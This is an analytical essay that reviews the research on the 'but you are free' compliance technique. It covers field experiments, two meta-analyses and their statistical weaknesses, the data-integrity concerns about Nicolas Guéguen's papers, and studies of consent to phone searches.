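Pascual, Meineri and colleagues designed their 2015 experiments to separate these theories. They reasoned that politeness and reciprocity depend on what people think of the asker, while commitment and reactance only require people to feel freer. If a mention of freedom unrelated to the request also raised compliance, politeness and reciprocity could not explain the increase.

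On a Sunday afternoon in a Breton seaside town, two 20-year-old women told 180 people that they were getting married in a month and could not afford a dress. Half the time, they added "You are free to refuse but" before asking for help. They changed T-shirts after every ten people. One T-shirt read LIBERTE, another read BELRETI, a meaningless rearrangement of the same letters, and the third was blank.

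| T-shirt | Gave money |
|---|---|
| LIBERTE | 61.7% |
| BELRETI | 45% |
| Blank | 33.3% |

LIBERTE clearly did better than the blank T-shirt. BELRETI is the fairer comparison, because both T-shirts had a strange word to read, and LIBERTE's advantage over it fell just short of statistical significance. When a woman wore LIBERTE and also spoke the reminder, 70% of people gave, the highest rate in the experiment. Pascual, Meineri and colleagues found that this was significantly higher than the combined rate among people who had met only one of the two references to freedom.

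That 70% is 21 of 30 people. By the same arithmetic, 16 of the 30 people who saw LIBERTE and heard no reminder gave money. A difference of five people between groups of 30 could easily be chance, so the evidence that two references to freedom work better than the T-shirt alone is weak.

The train station experiment was meant to confirm the result with a symbol of freedom. The three men who asked for bus change wore a large badge, either blank or with a picture of the Statue of Liberty. The picture made no difference. Pascual, Meineri and colleagues suggest that the statue may remind French people of New York rather than freedom, or that rushed travellers did not look at it. They admit that politeness and reciprocity remain possible explanations, because those theories also predict that the picture would have no effect.

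The logic of the test has a further weakness, because the word on a woman's T-shirt also changes what people think of her. LIBERTE is the first word of France's national motto, and a woman who wears it may seem public-spirited or fun. The women also changed T-shirts after every ten people, so the weather, the crowd or their mood could have varied along with the word.

The T-shirt result also does not fit well with Brehm's version of reactance. In his theory, a person wants back the particular freedom that someone threatened, which here is the freedom to keep walking and keep her money. The word LIBERTE does not restore that freedom or even refer to it. If the effect is real, it looks more like a loose association between ideas than reactance. Commitment theory has the same problem, since the word has no bearing on who decides whether to pay for the dress.

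### Telling people that they will refuse

Guéguen's 2016 experiment tested how a sentence that seems to threaten people's freedom, rather than support it, affects compliance. Three men aged 20, wearing the red T-shirts and badges of a charity for sick children, stopped people in two Breton towns shortly before Christmas and asked for a minute of their time. The men told those who agreed about the charity, then asked them for a donation. For half of the 640 participants, they began the request with "You will probably refuse, but".

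Without that sentence, 25% of people gave money, and with it 39.1% did. The odds ratio is 1.9, close to that of the freedom reminder in other experiments. The average gifts were about the same, at 2.44 and 2.25 euros.

Guéguen explained this with reactance. A stranger who predicts your refusal seems to deny you the freedom to say yes, and you take that freedom back by giving. This is consistent with the reactance explanation of BYAF, because in Brehm's theory people lean towards whichever option someone threatens, which is refusing when a request is pushy and agreeing when the requester predicts a refusal.

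Reactance then explains a rise in compliance both when a sentence removes a threat and when it creates one, which makes the theory hard to test unless researchers know in advance which option a sentence threatens, and how much. "You will probably refuse" could even work as a reminder of freedom. Someone who says it shows that he expects a no and will not be surprised or hurt by it, which would make refusing easier and the request less threatening. Guéguen's result fits this explanation and the opposite one equally well.

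He also proposed impression management as an explanation. People who hear that they will probably refuse to help sick children may infer that the speaker thinks they are mean, and give to show that they aren't. Given the charity and the season, this seems to me at least as likely as reactance to be the main reason people gave here.

Guéguen did not ask people how they felt about the request. A simple question such as "Did he seem to think badly of you?" would have helped separate the two accounts.

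### Combining the reminder with other techniques

Researchers can also study how the reminder works by adding it to a technique whose mechanism they think they understand. In the door-in-the-face technique, the asker first makes a request so large that nearly everyone refuses, then asks for what he wanted all along. One explanation is that people feel guilty about refusing and make up for it by agreeing to the second request.

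Meineri, Dupré and colleagues (2016), in *Door-in-the-Face and But-You-Are-Free*, tested the two techniques separately and together in appeals for non-profit organisations, with 120 people in one experiment and 1,292 in another. Compliance was higher in all three conditions than with a direct request. In the larger experiment, people who met both techniques also gave more money on average than those asked directly. Meineri and colleagues interpret the results in terms of responsibility and guilt.

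The psychologists who ran the social-proof study drew a different conclusion. *Does “chaining” always work towards compliance gaining?* reports that combining door-in-the-face with the reminder of freedom worked no better than either technique alone. Pascual, Salanova and colleagues argue that door-in-the-face puts people under an obligation, which is external pressure, while the reminder appeals to their own will, and that the two interfere with each other.

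When a second technique adds little to the first, that is weak evidence about how they work, because the result fits two opposite explanations. Both techniques may work through guilt, so the second adds little once the first has made people feel guilty. Or they may work in conflicting ways, so the second undoes some of the first's effect.

Experiments are a little more informative when combining techniques increases their effect. Studies in 2006 and 2010 found that the reminder that people are free to refuse and the foot-in-the-door technique worked better together than separately. Commitment theory predicts this because a person who has done a small favour can feel committed to it, and the reminder makes the favour feel more freely chosen.

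### The social-proof study

Pascual, Salanova and colleagues expected social proof to combine badly with the reminder, because "many people have already given" presses people to conform while "you are free" tells them they can do as they like. In an earlier experiment, from 2014, signs above ashtrays told smokers that most people put their butts there, that they were free to do so, or both. The double message worked no better than the single ones.

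Two studies tested the phrase on 2,204 passers-by in four cities. Study 1 had 628 participants in Shanghai and Bordeaux, and Study 2 had 1,576 in Bizerte (Tunisia), Chișinău (Moldova) and Bordeaux. Students stopped people who were walking alone and asked for a donation towards cancer prevention and detection, using four scripts: the request alone, the request with "many people have already made donations to the association", the request followed by "But of course, you are free to accept or refuse", and the request with both sentences.

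| Share who donated | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Social proof | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Reminder | 27.6% | 32.5% |
| Social proof and reminder | 19.1% | 29.9% |

In Study 1, the reminder alone had an odds ratio of 2.63 and social proof alone 1.91. The two together had an odds ratio of about 1.6, with an interval from 0.88 to 3.0. The combination did not differ significantly from either the plain request or the reminder alone, so the result does not show that it had no effect.

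Study 2 had more participants and gave clearer results. All three scripts did better than the plain request, with odds ratios of 2.08 for the reminder, 2.10 for social proof and 1.85 for both together. The combined script persuaded 30% of the people who heard it, but would have persuaded about half if each effect had kept its full size.

The reminder's effect also seemed larger in France and Moldova than in China and Tunisia, but Pascual and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between countries in the size of the techniques' effects.

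After each answer in Study 2, the students explained the experiment and asked people for their reasons. The most common reason for refusing was lack of money, and the most common reason for giving was that cancer had affected the donor or the donor's family. Only two of the 18 kinds of reason varied with the script. People who heard the plain request were more likely to say they were in a hurry (7.8%, against 2.2% to 3.8% for the other scripts), and people who heard about other donors were more likely to say they enjoyed helping. These two differences are weak evidence, because about one in 18 comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. None of the 18 kinds of reason was about feeling free or feeling pressured.

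### Fixed turns and people who walked off

The students rotated through the four scripts in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random, changing scripts with each passer-by (in Tunisia, after every two). A student therefore always knew which script came next and could choose whom to stop for it, perhaps without noticing. One student collected all the French data in Study 1 and one collected all the Moldovan data in Study 2, so a single person's habits could affect hundreds of observations.

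A more interesting problem is that Pascual and colleagues excluded anyone who walked off before the student finished the script. The plain script ends with "would you help us please?", so a man who shakes his head at that question and keeps walking counts as a refusal. In the reminder script, another sentence follows the question, so if he does the same, he leaves before the script ends and they exclude him from the data.

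This can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that 100 people hear each script and 15 of them would give whatever the student says. With the plain script, the rate is 15%. If 25 unwilling people walk off during the reminder and are not counted, the rate becomes 15 out of 75, or 20%, although the reminder persuaded no one.

Early departures could explain the whole result only if about 54% of the people who got the reminder script in Study 1, and about 42% in Study 2, had left before the end. Those shares are high for a sentence that takes two or three seconds, though many people walk past fundraisers without stopping.

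Walk-offs probably inflated the reminder's effect, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. The combined script was the longest, so it gave unwilling people the most time to leave. If walk-offs had produced the whole effect, that script should have had the highest donation rate, but in both studies its rate was lower than the rate for the reminder alone. Counting everyone the students approached, including the people who left, would have avoided this inflation.

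### Which explanations survive

Until 2016, researchers testing these explanations inferred people's feelings from their donations. Carpenter and Pascual (2016), in *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations*, measured one of these feelings directly. In an online survey of 131 people in the US, they compared a direct request, a polite request and a request with the reminder. People found the request with the reminder the least threatening to their freedom. They then tried the three versions on 840 people in France, Norway and the US, sometimes asking for themselves and sometimes for a group. The request with the reminder got the most compliance.

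This is the best evidence for reduced reactance as an explanation of BYAF. It also counts against politeness as the explanation, since a polite request should then have worked about as well. But one group rated the threat and another decided whether to help, so nobody can check whether the people who felt less threatened were the ones who agreed.

A softer version of the politeness account holds that the reminder makes the asker seem friendlier, and that people help those they like. Secrieru and Carpenter (2017), in *Examining Mindlessness and Friendliness in the Evoking-Freedom Compliance-Gaining Technique*, tested this with data on 720 people from six studies in France, Romania and Russia, and the model fitted poorly. They also found that people who heard the reminder complied more often if they remembered it. This suggests that people have to notice the phrase for it to work, which is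 hard to reconcile with the idea that it works without their thinking about it. But someone who stops, listens and finds a coin also has more reason to remember the conversation, so the memory may be a result of helping.

The commitment explanation has less support than its prominence in the French literature suggests. None of these experiments measured commitment. The explanation also requires the reminder to make people feel freer, but *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* describes earlier studies in which telling people that they could refuse to hand over their unlocked phones did not make them feel freer. The wider idea that free choice binds people to their acts is also in doubt. Psychologists have long tested it with the induced-compliance paradigm, in which people act against their own opinions and researchers see whether those who felt free to decline change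 their opinions to match. After a replication of it in many laboratories, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, expressed "substantial concerns" about the paradigm's reliability. That evidence is about changes of opinion rather than favours, so it weakens the commitment explanation without refuting it.

Reciprocity has little direct support, and the T-shirt experiment counts against it only if its result holds up. Guilt and social responsibility are still possible explanations, mainly because hardly anyone has tested them. In the experiments described here, nobody asked the people who refused how they felt about refusing.

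Experiments could easily add a second researcher, waiting round the corner, to ask everyone who refused how hard it was to say no. If the reminder reduces reactance, people who heard it should say that refusing was easier, or harder if it works through guilt.

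## Two meta-analyses and the doubts about the data, 2013 to 2025

Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of the "but you are free" (BYAF) technique in a 2013 meta-analysis, and Fillon and colleagues pooled 52 experiments in 2023. Both analyses found that reminding people that they were free to refuse raised compliance on average, but the later one also gave strong reasons to doubt the average. In the years between, other researchers questioned many papers by Nicolas Guéguen, who co-wrote the first BYAF experiment and many later ones.

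### Does the phrase double compliance?

Carpenter concluded that the technique works in most contexts, whatever the type of request. Pascual, Meineri and colleagues quote his weighted average in *Operationalizations of the “but you are free” technique with the word liberty* as a φ (phi) of 0.13. Phi is a correlation between two yes-or-no facts, here whether people heard the reminder and whether they complied. It is 0 if the reminder makes no difference and 1 if everybody who hears it complies and nobody else does. For two groups of equal size:

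φ = difference between the two compliance rates / (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

Here p is the average of the two rates. In the train station experiment, the difference between the rates was 0.088 and p was 0.25, so φ was 0.10, a little below Carpenter's average.

Popular articles simplified Carpenter's result. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reported that researchers had tested over 22,000 people and found that the phrase doubled the chance of a yes. Vice's *Get what you want from people by making them think they have a choice* claimed that it "consistently doubled" the chance. Whether a φ of 0.13 amounts to doubling depends on the baseline compliance rate.

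| Agree without the reminder | Agree with it, if φ is 0.13 | Times as likely to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.2% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 31.4% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 42.5% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 62.9% | 1.3 |

The claim is nearly right for requests that only one person in ten would grant without the reminder, but it is wrong for more ordinary favours. The word "consistently" is even less accurate. In all three 2015 experiments (the spider, the wedding dress and the train station), people who heard the reminder were only about 1.4 times as likely to agree as those who did not.

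### Fifty-two experiments

Fillon and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose among analyses after seeing the results. One of the four researchers, Alexandre Pascual, was Guéguen's co-author on the first experiment in 2000, so he was helping judge his own work. That could have made the team lenient, but their published conclusions are much harsher than Carpenter's.

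They took 74 effect sizes from 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average g of 0.44, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.51. To see what this means in practice, suppose that 30% of people agree to a plain request:

Odds without the reminder = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429

Odds ratio = e^(0.44 × 1.814) = 2.22

Odds with the reminder = 0.429 × 2.22 = 0.952

Agreement with the reminder = 0.952 / 1.952 = 49%

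Carpenter's φ gives 42.5% from the same starting point, which corresponds to a g of about 0.30. The two averages agree better if most of the requests had low baselines, because at a 10% baseline a φ of 0.13 corresponds to a g of about 0.42. They could also differ because of how the analysts weighted the studies, since a random-effects analysis gives small studies more influence than weighting by sample size does and will produce a higher average if small studies found larger effects.

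The reminder worked better face to face than through other kinds of contact. No other moderator (a study feature that might change the size of the effect) was statistically significant, and studies published after Carpenter's analysis gave much the same results as earlier ones. In the abstract of their 2020 preprint, Fillon and colleagues attribute the other null results to having too few studies in some categories, so the wording or type of request may still make a difference.

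The participant numbers are odd. The 2023 analysis covers ten more studies than Carpenter's but about 2,500 fewer people, if PsyBlog's figure of 22,000 is right. The 2020 preprint gave 28,759 participants, with the same number of studies and effect sizes and exactly the same average and interval. If the team had dropped a third of its data, the average would probably have moved a little, so the team more likely changed how it counted people.

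It is easy to count participants twice in these totals. If an experiment has one control group and two versions of the reminder, with 100 people in each, it has 300 participants, but adding them up comparison by comparison gives 400 because the control group is counted twice. The 2013 total could include this kind of double counting, or Carpenter could have included studies that the later team left out. Fillon and colleagues do not explain the change in either abstract. It matters little for the average, but the figure of 22,000 people is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests.

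### The seven studies with a low risk of bias

Fillon and colleagues also rated how far each study's design could have distorted its result, and judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias. A street experiment can easily miss that standard because the person who gives the reminder often also records the answer and may choose whom to stop.

| Studies | Hedges' g (95% interval) | Agreement with the reminder, if 30% agree without it |
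|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.44 (0.36 to 0.51) | 49% (45% to 52%) |
| Seven with a low risk of bias | 0.11 (−0.18 to 0.40) | 34% (24% to 47%) |

The abstract describes the seven studies as showing "no effect", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The data are compatible with anything from a reminder that puts off six people in a hundred to one that wins over seventeen. A single experiment with about 130 people in each group would give an interval as wide as this one. The top of the interval overlaps the range for all the experiments, so the seven studies don't rule out an effect nearly as large as the overall average.

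Still, chance probably doesn't explain why the low-risk studies found smaller effects than the others. The standard error of their average is about 0.15, and the gap between 0.11 and 0.44 is a little over twice that. By this rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

The obvious reason for the smaller effects in the low-risk studies is that careful designs remove the errors that inflated the other results. But it is also much easier to randomise people and hide the script from the person recording the answers when the request arrives by e-mail or on a website. If most of the low-risk studies were done that way, their smaller effects might be due to the medium, since Fillon and colleagues found that the reminder works better face to face. Seven studies are too few to separate these explanations.

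### The R-index and the expected discovery rate

Fillon and colleagues also tested whether the published results looked too good for the size of the experiments. Both of their tests depend on statistical power, which is an experiment's chance of giving a statistically significant result if the effect is real and has a given size.

The R-index compares how often studies succeeded with how often they should have. Suppose that half of all published tests of some technique are significant, although the typical test had only a 30% chance of being so. The literature then contains 20 percentage points too many successes, and the R-index subtracts this excess from the typical power:

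R-index = median power − (share of significant results − median power)

R-index = 30% − (50% − 30%) = 10%

Fillon and colleagues got 9.77%, close to the figure in this invented example, and called it "critically low". The index is a penalised score, not a probability, so this result does not mean that one study in ten would replicate. The index is also noisy, because analysts have to estimate each study's power from its own result.

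The other test, z-curve, uses only the significant results. When an effect is strong, many of these results fall well past the significance threshold, and when it is weak or absent, most fall just past it. Z-curve uses this spread to estimate how many tests researchers ran in total, including unpublished ones. The expected discovery rate is the estimated share of all these tests that were significant.

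For BYAF, this rate was 6%. If the reminder never had any effect, about 5% of tests would still be significant by chance at the conventional threshold, so 6% is barely above the lowest value the measure can take.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 tests are significant. In the worst case, 989 of the tests look for an effect that does not exist, and about 49 of these are significant by chance. The other 11 look for a real effect and all find it. About 82% of the significant results would be false positives. That share would be lower if tests of real effects sometimes missed them, as they surely do.

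This 6% is hard to reconcile with an average g of 0.44. If the 19,528 participants were spread evenly over the 74 comparisons, each would have about 130 people per group. From a 30% baseline, an experiment that large would detect a g of 0.44 nearly 90% of the time, but a g of 0.11 only about 12% of the time. The expected discovery rate therefore fits the result of the seven low-risk studies much better than the overall average.

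Z-curve needs many significant results to give a precise estimate, and here it had only 74 comparisons, of which only some were significant. The 6% is good evidence that something is wrong with the literature, but it doesn't reliably show how large the problem is.

### How many people an experiment needs

The same arithmetic shows how large a new experiment would have to be. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. For two groups with compliance rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

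n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. The difference between the rates is squared, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

| If the true effect is | Agreement rises from 30% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
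| The average of all 52 experiments | 49% | About 100 |
| Carpenter's average | 42.5% | About 230 |
| The average of the seven low-risk studies | 34% | About 1,800 |

Fillon and colleagues report that most recent studies were too small to detect the effect that Carpenter found. In 2015, for example, the spider experiment had about 60 people in each group, the wedding-dress experiment 90 and the train station experiment 160. Assuming Carpenter's effect and a 30% baseline compliance rate, their chances of a significant result were about 30%, 42% and 65%. The one significant result among the three is therefore in line with the one or two that would be expected.

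That is mildly reassuring about those three experiments, because it looks like honest reporting of a modest effect. It also shows why counting successes and failures is a bad way to judge the phrase. With samples this small, a reminder that really raises compliance by 12 points will often seem to have no effect.

None of these experiments had close to 1,800 people per group. If the true effect is about as large as in the low-risk studies, nearly every experiment on BYAF was too small to detect it reliably, and those that did detect it overestimated it.

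### The record on Guéguen's other papers

Publication bias and small samples can distort a literature even when every researcher reports accurately, but the doubts about Guéguen's work concern whether the data themselves are reliable.

In 2017, Nick Brown and James Heathers, who look for errors in published research, released a critique of ten articles that Guéguen had written alone. They pointed to very large effects from trivial changes, statistical errors, and fieldwork that seemed impossible to organise without money or records. In one study, all 500 young women researchers stopped in the street agreed to give their age. In another, 99 helpers gave breath tests to 1,965 people leaving bars, and the article mentioned no funding.

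Some of their checks are simple arithmetic. Brown's *A blast from the past* (2024) applies a test called GRIM to a more recent article that Guéguen co-wrote. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. An average of 5.35 from 25 such ratings is therefore impossible, and an article that reports one contains a mistake somewhere.

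Yes-or-no results allow a similar check, and the BYAF experiments pass it. In the mall experiment, 47.5% of 40 people is exactly 19. In the T-shirt experiment, the number of people who gave money totals 84 both by script and by T-shirt. But this is a weak test, because the figures would still be consistent if helpers had misjudged or misrecorded answers.

Brown and Heathers first took their concerns to the French Psychological Society, which replied that it was not an ethics committee and could not resolve such cases. According to Brown, Guéguen's main defence was that he had trusted untrained students to do good fieldwork. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks corrections to the scientific record, reported that his university, the Université de Bretagne-Sud, cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019.

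The critics wrote at that time that they "have not made, and do not make, any specific allegations of fraud", in a statement reproduced in the statistics blog post *Any research object with a strong and obvious series of inconsistencies …*. They argued that readers can distrust a paper with many inconsistencies without knowing whether these come from typing errors, bad analysis or something worse. Brown used stronger language in 2024 about one article, which was not about freedom reminders.

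Journals made their own decisions about Guéguen's papers. The most relevant here is the *International Review of Social Psychology*, which investigated six of them, including two about freedom language. Its chief editors, Darnon and Klein (2019), describe the case in *Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen*. They asked the psychologist Hans IJzerman to investigate, and he appointed four independent methodologists to check the statistics. He also asked for data files and any evidence that the studies had taken place.

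The investigators found errors in all six papers. IJzerman's report raised suspicions of misconduct about two of them and recommended retracting both. Neither was about freedom reminders. The report's definition of misconduct covered gross negligence as well as intent. Darnon and Klein had promised to follow the recommendations but decided not to retract anything. Their reasons were that Guéguen had eventually responded, that research standards had changed since the papers came out between 2002 and 2011, and that misconduct was hard to establish with enough certainty.

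The investigators recommended an erratum for the older of the two papers on freedom language, by Pascual and Guéguen (2002), whose French title calls the technique "the paradox of a manipulative freedom". Pascual therefore published a *Correction* in 2019 and then an erratum to the correction in 2021. The other paper, by Dufourcq-Brana, Pascual and Guéguen (2006), combines a declaration of freedom with the foot-in-the-door technique. The investigators thought its errors serious enough that the findings might be unreliable, and the editors issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers.

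The 2006 paper was part of the limited evidence that commitment explains the phrase's effect, and its result now deserves little weight.

Pascual answered the investigators' questions and agreed with the text of the expression of concern. Guéguen answered only at the last stage and did not let the editors publish his response. This is some reason to be more confident in the experiments that Pascual ran with others, but it is not evidence about any particular dataset.

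Other journals have acted on papers about different subjects.

| Journal | Action | Papers about freedom reminders |
|---|---|---|
| *International Review of Social Psychology* | Five expressions of concern and one correction, 2019 | Two |
| *Letters on Evolutionary Behavioral Science* | One expression of concern, 2020 | None |
| *Social Influence* | Four expressions of concern, 2024 | None |
| *Perceptual and Motor Skills* | Five expressions of concern, 2023, then retraction of the same five papers, February 2025 | None |

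*Expression of Concern About Dr. Nicolas Guéguen's Article* (2020) reports no decisive evidence of misconduct but advises readers to be very cautious about the results. The editors of *Social Influence* reviewed everything Guéguen had published in the journal and had significant concerns about four papers. One of the four, which tested whether people give more money to someone already holding a few coins, used a method similar to that of the bus-fare experiment.

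The retractions are the most serious step so far. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* gives the journal's reasons, which include implausible methods, a lack of ethics approval and informed consent, and data that were implausible or incorrectly analysed. Two of the five papers are compliance experiments on whether touching people makes them more likely to grant a request. Guéguen did not respond to the site's request for comment. When the same papers received expressions of concern, Brown said in Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author earns five expressions of concern* (2023) that he had previously read only one of them.

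In 2002, *Perceptual and Motor Skills* also published a test of the freedom reminder in computer-mediated requests, by Guéguen, Pascual and two colleagues. That article is not among the five. Brown estimates that the problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more", but no journal has made that finding.

### How much the averages depend on Guéguen

A sceptic could reasonably ask how much of the BYAF effect would remain without Guéguen's papers. His first-author article from 2013 contains at least 13 experiments. If Fillon and colleagues included all of them, that article supplies about a quarter of their 52.

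Leaving out his papers would probably lower the average without bringing it to zero. If all the other experiments had found no effect, his would need an average g of 0.44 / 0.25 = 1.76 to produce the overall result if they carried a quarter of the weight, or 0.88 if they carried half. The bus-fare experiment reached about 1.2, but the spider experiment and the one with "you will probably refuse" were both below 0.4.

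The same reasoning does not rule out publication bias in the average, because that bias can affect every research group at once. Fillon and colleagues put their materials online, so anyone can repeat the analysis without Guéguen's papers and with the real weights. The calculation here also does not account for his co-authors. Pascual has worked on many of the other experiments, and Carpenter later ran experiments with him, so there are fewer independent research groups than one would expect from the number of papers.

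### An independent test in the United States

*Free to Say No* (*Journal of Social Psychology*, 2019) reports two field experiments by the psychologist Sally Farley and four colleagues, an American team that included none of the French researchers. They approached people on an urban university campus, and in both experiments significantly more people complied when they heard "feel free to say no".

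According to the behavioural design consultancy Irrational Labs, 45% agreed to the plain request in both experiments. With the reminder, 76% agreed to fill in a questionnaire and 95% agreed to lend their phone.

| Request | Agreed without the reminder | Agreed with it | Odds ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for a class | 45% | 76% | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| Borrowing a phone | 45% | 95% | 23 | 1.7 |

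The precision of these figures depends on how many people the team approached. For the phone request, the interval for the odds ratio would run from about 2.6 to 200 with 20 people in each group, and from about 9 to 62 with 100. Both intervals exclude 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. If the rates are right, 19 out of every 20 people handed their phone to a stranger who had just told them they were free to refuse. The effect size, g = 1.7, is larger than in the bus-fare experiment and about four times the average in the 2023 meta-analysis. Perhaps students are unusually willing to help someone who looks like another student, but that should also have made more of them agree to the plain request.

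*Free to Say No* is therefore better evidence that the reminder has some effect than that the effect is large. It removes the worry that the effect appears only in papers by one group, but does little to rule out bias from experimenters who know which script they are using.

### A smaller effect, or none shown

Researchers could conclude from this evidence that the reminder raises compliance, but by much less than Guéguen and Pascual first found. They could also conclude that nobody has yet shown an effect, because the only studies with a sound design gave an average that chance could easily explain.

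The first argument for a smaller but real effect is that the positive results come from varied settings. People gave more after the reminder in France, Moldova and the United States, to different askers and for different favours. Publication bias can produce a run of positive results when there is no effect, but we would not then expect published failures such as the train station experiment, whose result fell just short of significance. The social-proof study of 2,204 passers-by also found odds ratios above 2, although its students did not randomise their scripts or count the people who walked off.

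Small faults that push many of the studies in the same direction could produce a respectable average effect even if the reminder does nothing. Helpers may be a little friendlier when they say the reminder, unwilling people may leave before it ends, and teams may be more likely to publish their successes. The low expected discovery rate fits this explanation.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight the 45 or so weaker experiments deserve. Without them, g is 0.11 with an interval that includes zero, so it is unclear whether the phrase works. Giving them even modest weight suggests a positive effect, probably between the low-risk average and Carpenter's. From a 30% baseline, that is a gain of 4 to 12 percentage points. This view seems somewhat more likely, because the American experiments are hard to explain if the phrase has no effect, but the evidence for it is not strong.

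The two views have similar practical consequences for anyone who wants to use the phrase. A charity should not expect its donations to double. If adding the reminder to its script raises the number of donors from 30 in a hundred to 34, it will need records of thousands of conversations to detect the difference.

A team at Cornell University later preregistered experiments on giving people words they could use to refuse. The researchers say their results are firmer on how free people felt than on whether they complied, so these experiments do not settle the question either.

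An experiment that could settle the question would need about 3,600 people, half of whom would hear the reminder, and the researchers would have to register the design in advance. A computer would choose the script after the helper had picked the person, someone out of earshot would record the answer, and the count would include everyone the helper approached. A third group, which would hear a filler sentence, would bring the total to 5,400. If the low-risk average is right, about 540 of the 1,800 people who heard the plain request would agree, compared with about 618 of the 1,800 who heard that they were free to refuse.

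## Whether people told they may refuse feel able to, 2019 to 2024

Compliance rates do not show whether people who are told they may refuse feel able to. In the United States, this is also a legal question. Police do not need a warrant to search someone who consents voluntarily, and more than 90% of warrantless searches rely on such consent. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. The Supreme Court does not require officers to tell people they can refuse, though many reformers want it to. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested whether such advice would help. In two preregistered laboratory studies, they asked 209 people to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search, and analysed data from 208.

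### A request for an unlocked phone

The participants were undergraduates at a university in the northeastern US who had come to take part in a study for $5. Before the study began, the experimenter, another undergraduate in everyday clothes, asked "can you please unlock your phone and hand it to me?" The experimenter's only explanation was that they needed to take the phone outside "to check for some things". If the participant agreed, the experimenter took the phone out of the room, waited five seconds and brought it back.

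Sommers and Bohns randomly assigned other participants to imagine this request instead. These participants sat in the same kind of laboratory, had met the same experimenter, and read the same words on paper, then said whether they would hand over their phones.

Of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones, 100 did. Among people who only imagined being asked, 28% said they would, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

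Everyone also rated, from 1 to 7, how easy, comfortable, free, awkward and pressured they felt, or would have felt, about saying no. Sommers and Bohns reversed the ratings for awkwardness and pressure and averaged all five into a score for felt freedom. People who got the request averaged 3.28, and people who imagined it averaged 4.14. This is a Cohen's d of 0.70. (Cohen's d is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.)

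The high rate of compliance does not prove that people acted against their wishes. They may not have minded a brief search in a university they trusted, and the people who only imagined the request may have misjudged how they would respond. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 people handed over their phones without hesitating, and only two voiced unease or objected. But in the second study, 17 people who had handed over their phones said a reasonable person would have refused. Sommers and Bohns think psychological pressure is the best explanation, but concede that their design cannot show which group revealed its true preferences.

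People underestimate compliance with other requests too. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people online a bonus for guessing how many had agreed, the average guess was 65%. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) then asked to read the search history on people's phones. 92% agreed, but only 27% of those who imagined the request said they would. They found a similar gap for bag searches, and again in a more representative sample with paid predictions.

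Surveys that measure how threatening a request feels by describing it have a weakness, because people may judge the request quite differently when someone is standing in front of them waiting for an answer. Carpenter and Pascual relied on such a survey for their finding that reminding people they are free to refuse makes a request less threatening.

### Advice of the right to refuse

Sommers and Bohns ran their second study the same way, except that the request ended with a freedom reminder for half the participants. The experimenter said "You have the right to refuse" and added that refusing would not affect their payment or participation. The study included 105 people who got the request and 95 who imagined getting it.

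| | No advice | Advice of the right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over their phone | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| Imagined the request and said they would | 12.2% | 30.4% |
| Believed they could refuse without penalty (both groups) | 30% | 81% |

People understood the advice that they could refuse, and they believed it. Four in five of those who received it were confident that they would lose nothing by refusing, while most of those who didn't were unsure what would happen. Most people given the advice still handed over their phones. Nine refused with the advice and five without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

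The advice did not significantly raise felt freedom either. Among people who got the request, the difference was d = 0.24 (p = 0.21), or a little under 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Sommers and Bohns accurately report no evidence that the advice made people feel freer, but the study was too small to show that it did not. With about 52 people in each group, the confidence interval for d is roughly −0.14 to 0.62. If the true effect were 0.24, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and the usual 80% chance would require about 270 people in each group.

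The guilt explanation predicts that people who heard the advice would find refusing harder. Their ratings pointed slightly in the opposite direction, and the interval includes only small effects in the predicted direction.

This study is also a small test of the BYAF technique, because some people in it heard no reminder. The odds of handing over the phone were about half as high with the advice as without it (odds ratio 0.52, interval about 0.16 to 1.7). The average effect that Fillon and colleagues found across all the BYAF experiments corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.2, which is above that interval. But compliance was already 90% without the advice, so an odds ratio of 2.2 would have raised it only to about 95%. The advice was also more formal than "but you are free to refuse", and it covered pay. The result suggests that a reminder does not always raise compliance, but it is weak evidence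 about how a reminder affects requests for spare change.

Among people who only imagined the request, the share who said they would hand over their phones rose from 12% to 30% with the advice, as BYAF predicts, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Sommers and Bohns had expected the opposite, and suggest that the advice made the request look friendlier to people who did not have to answer it. A judge or policy-maker who reads such a reminder on paper may therefore overestimate how much it helps the person who hears it.

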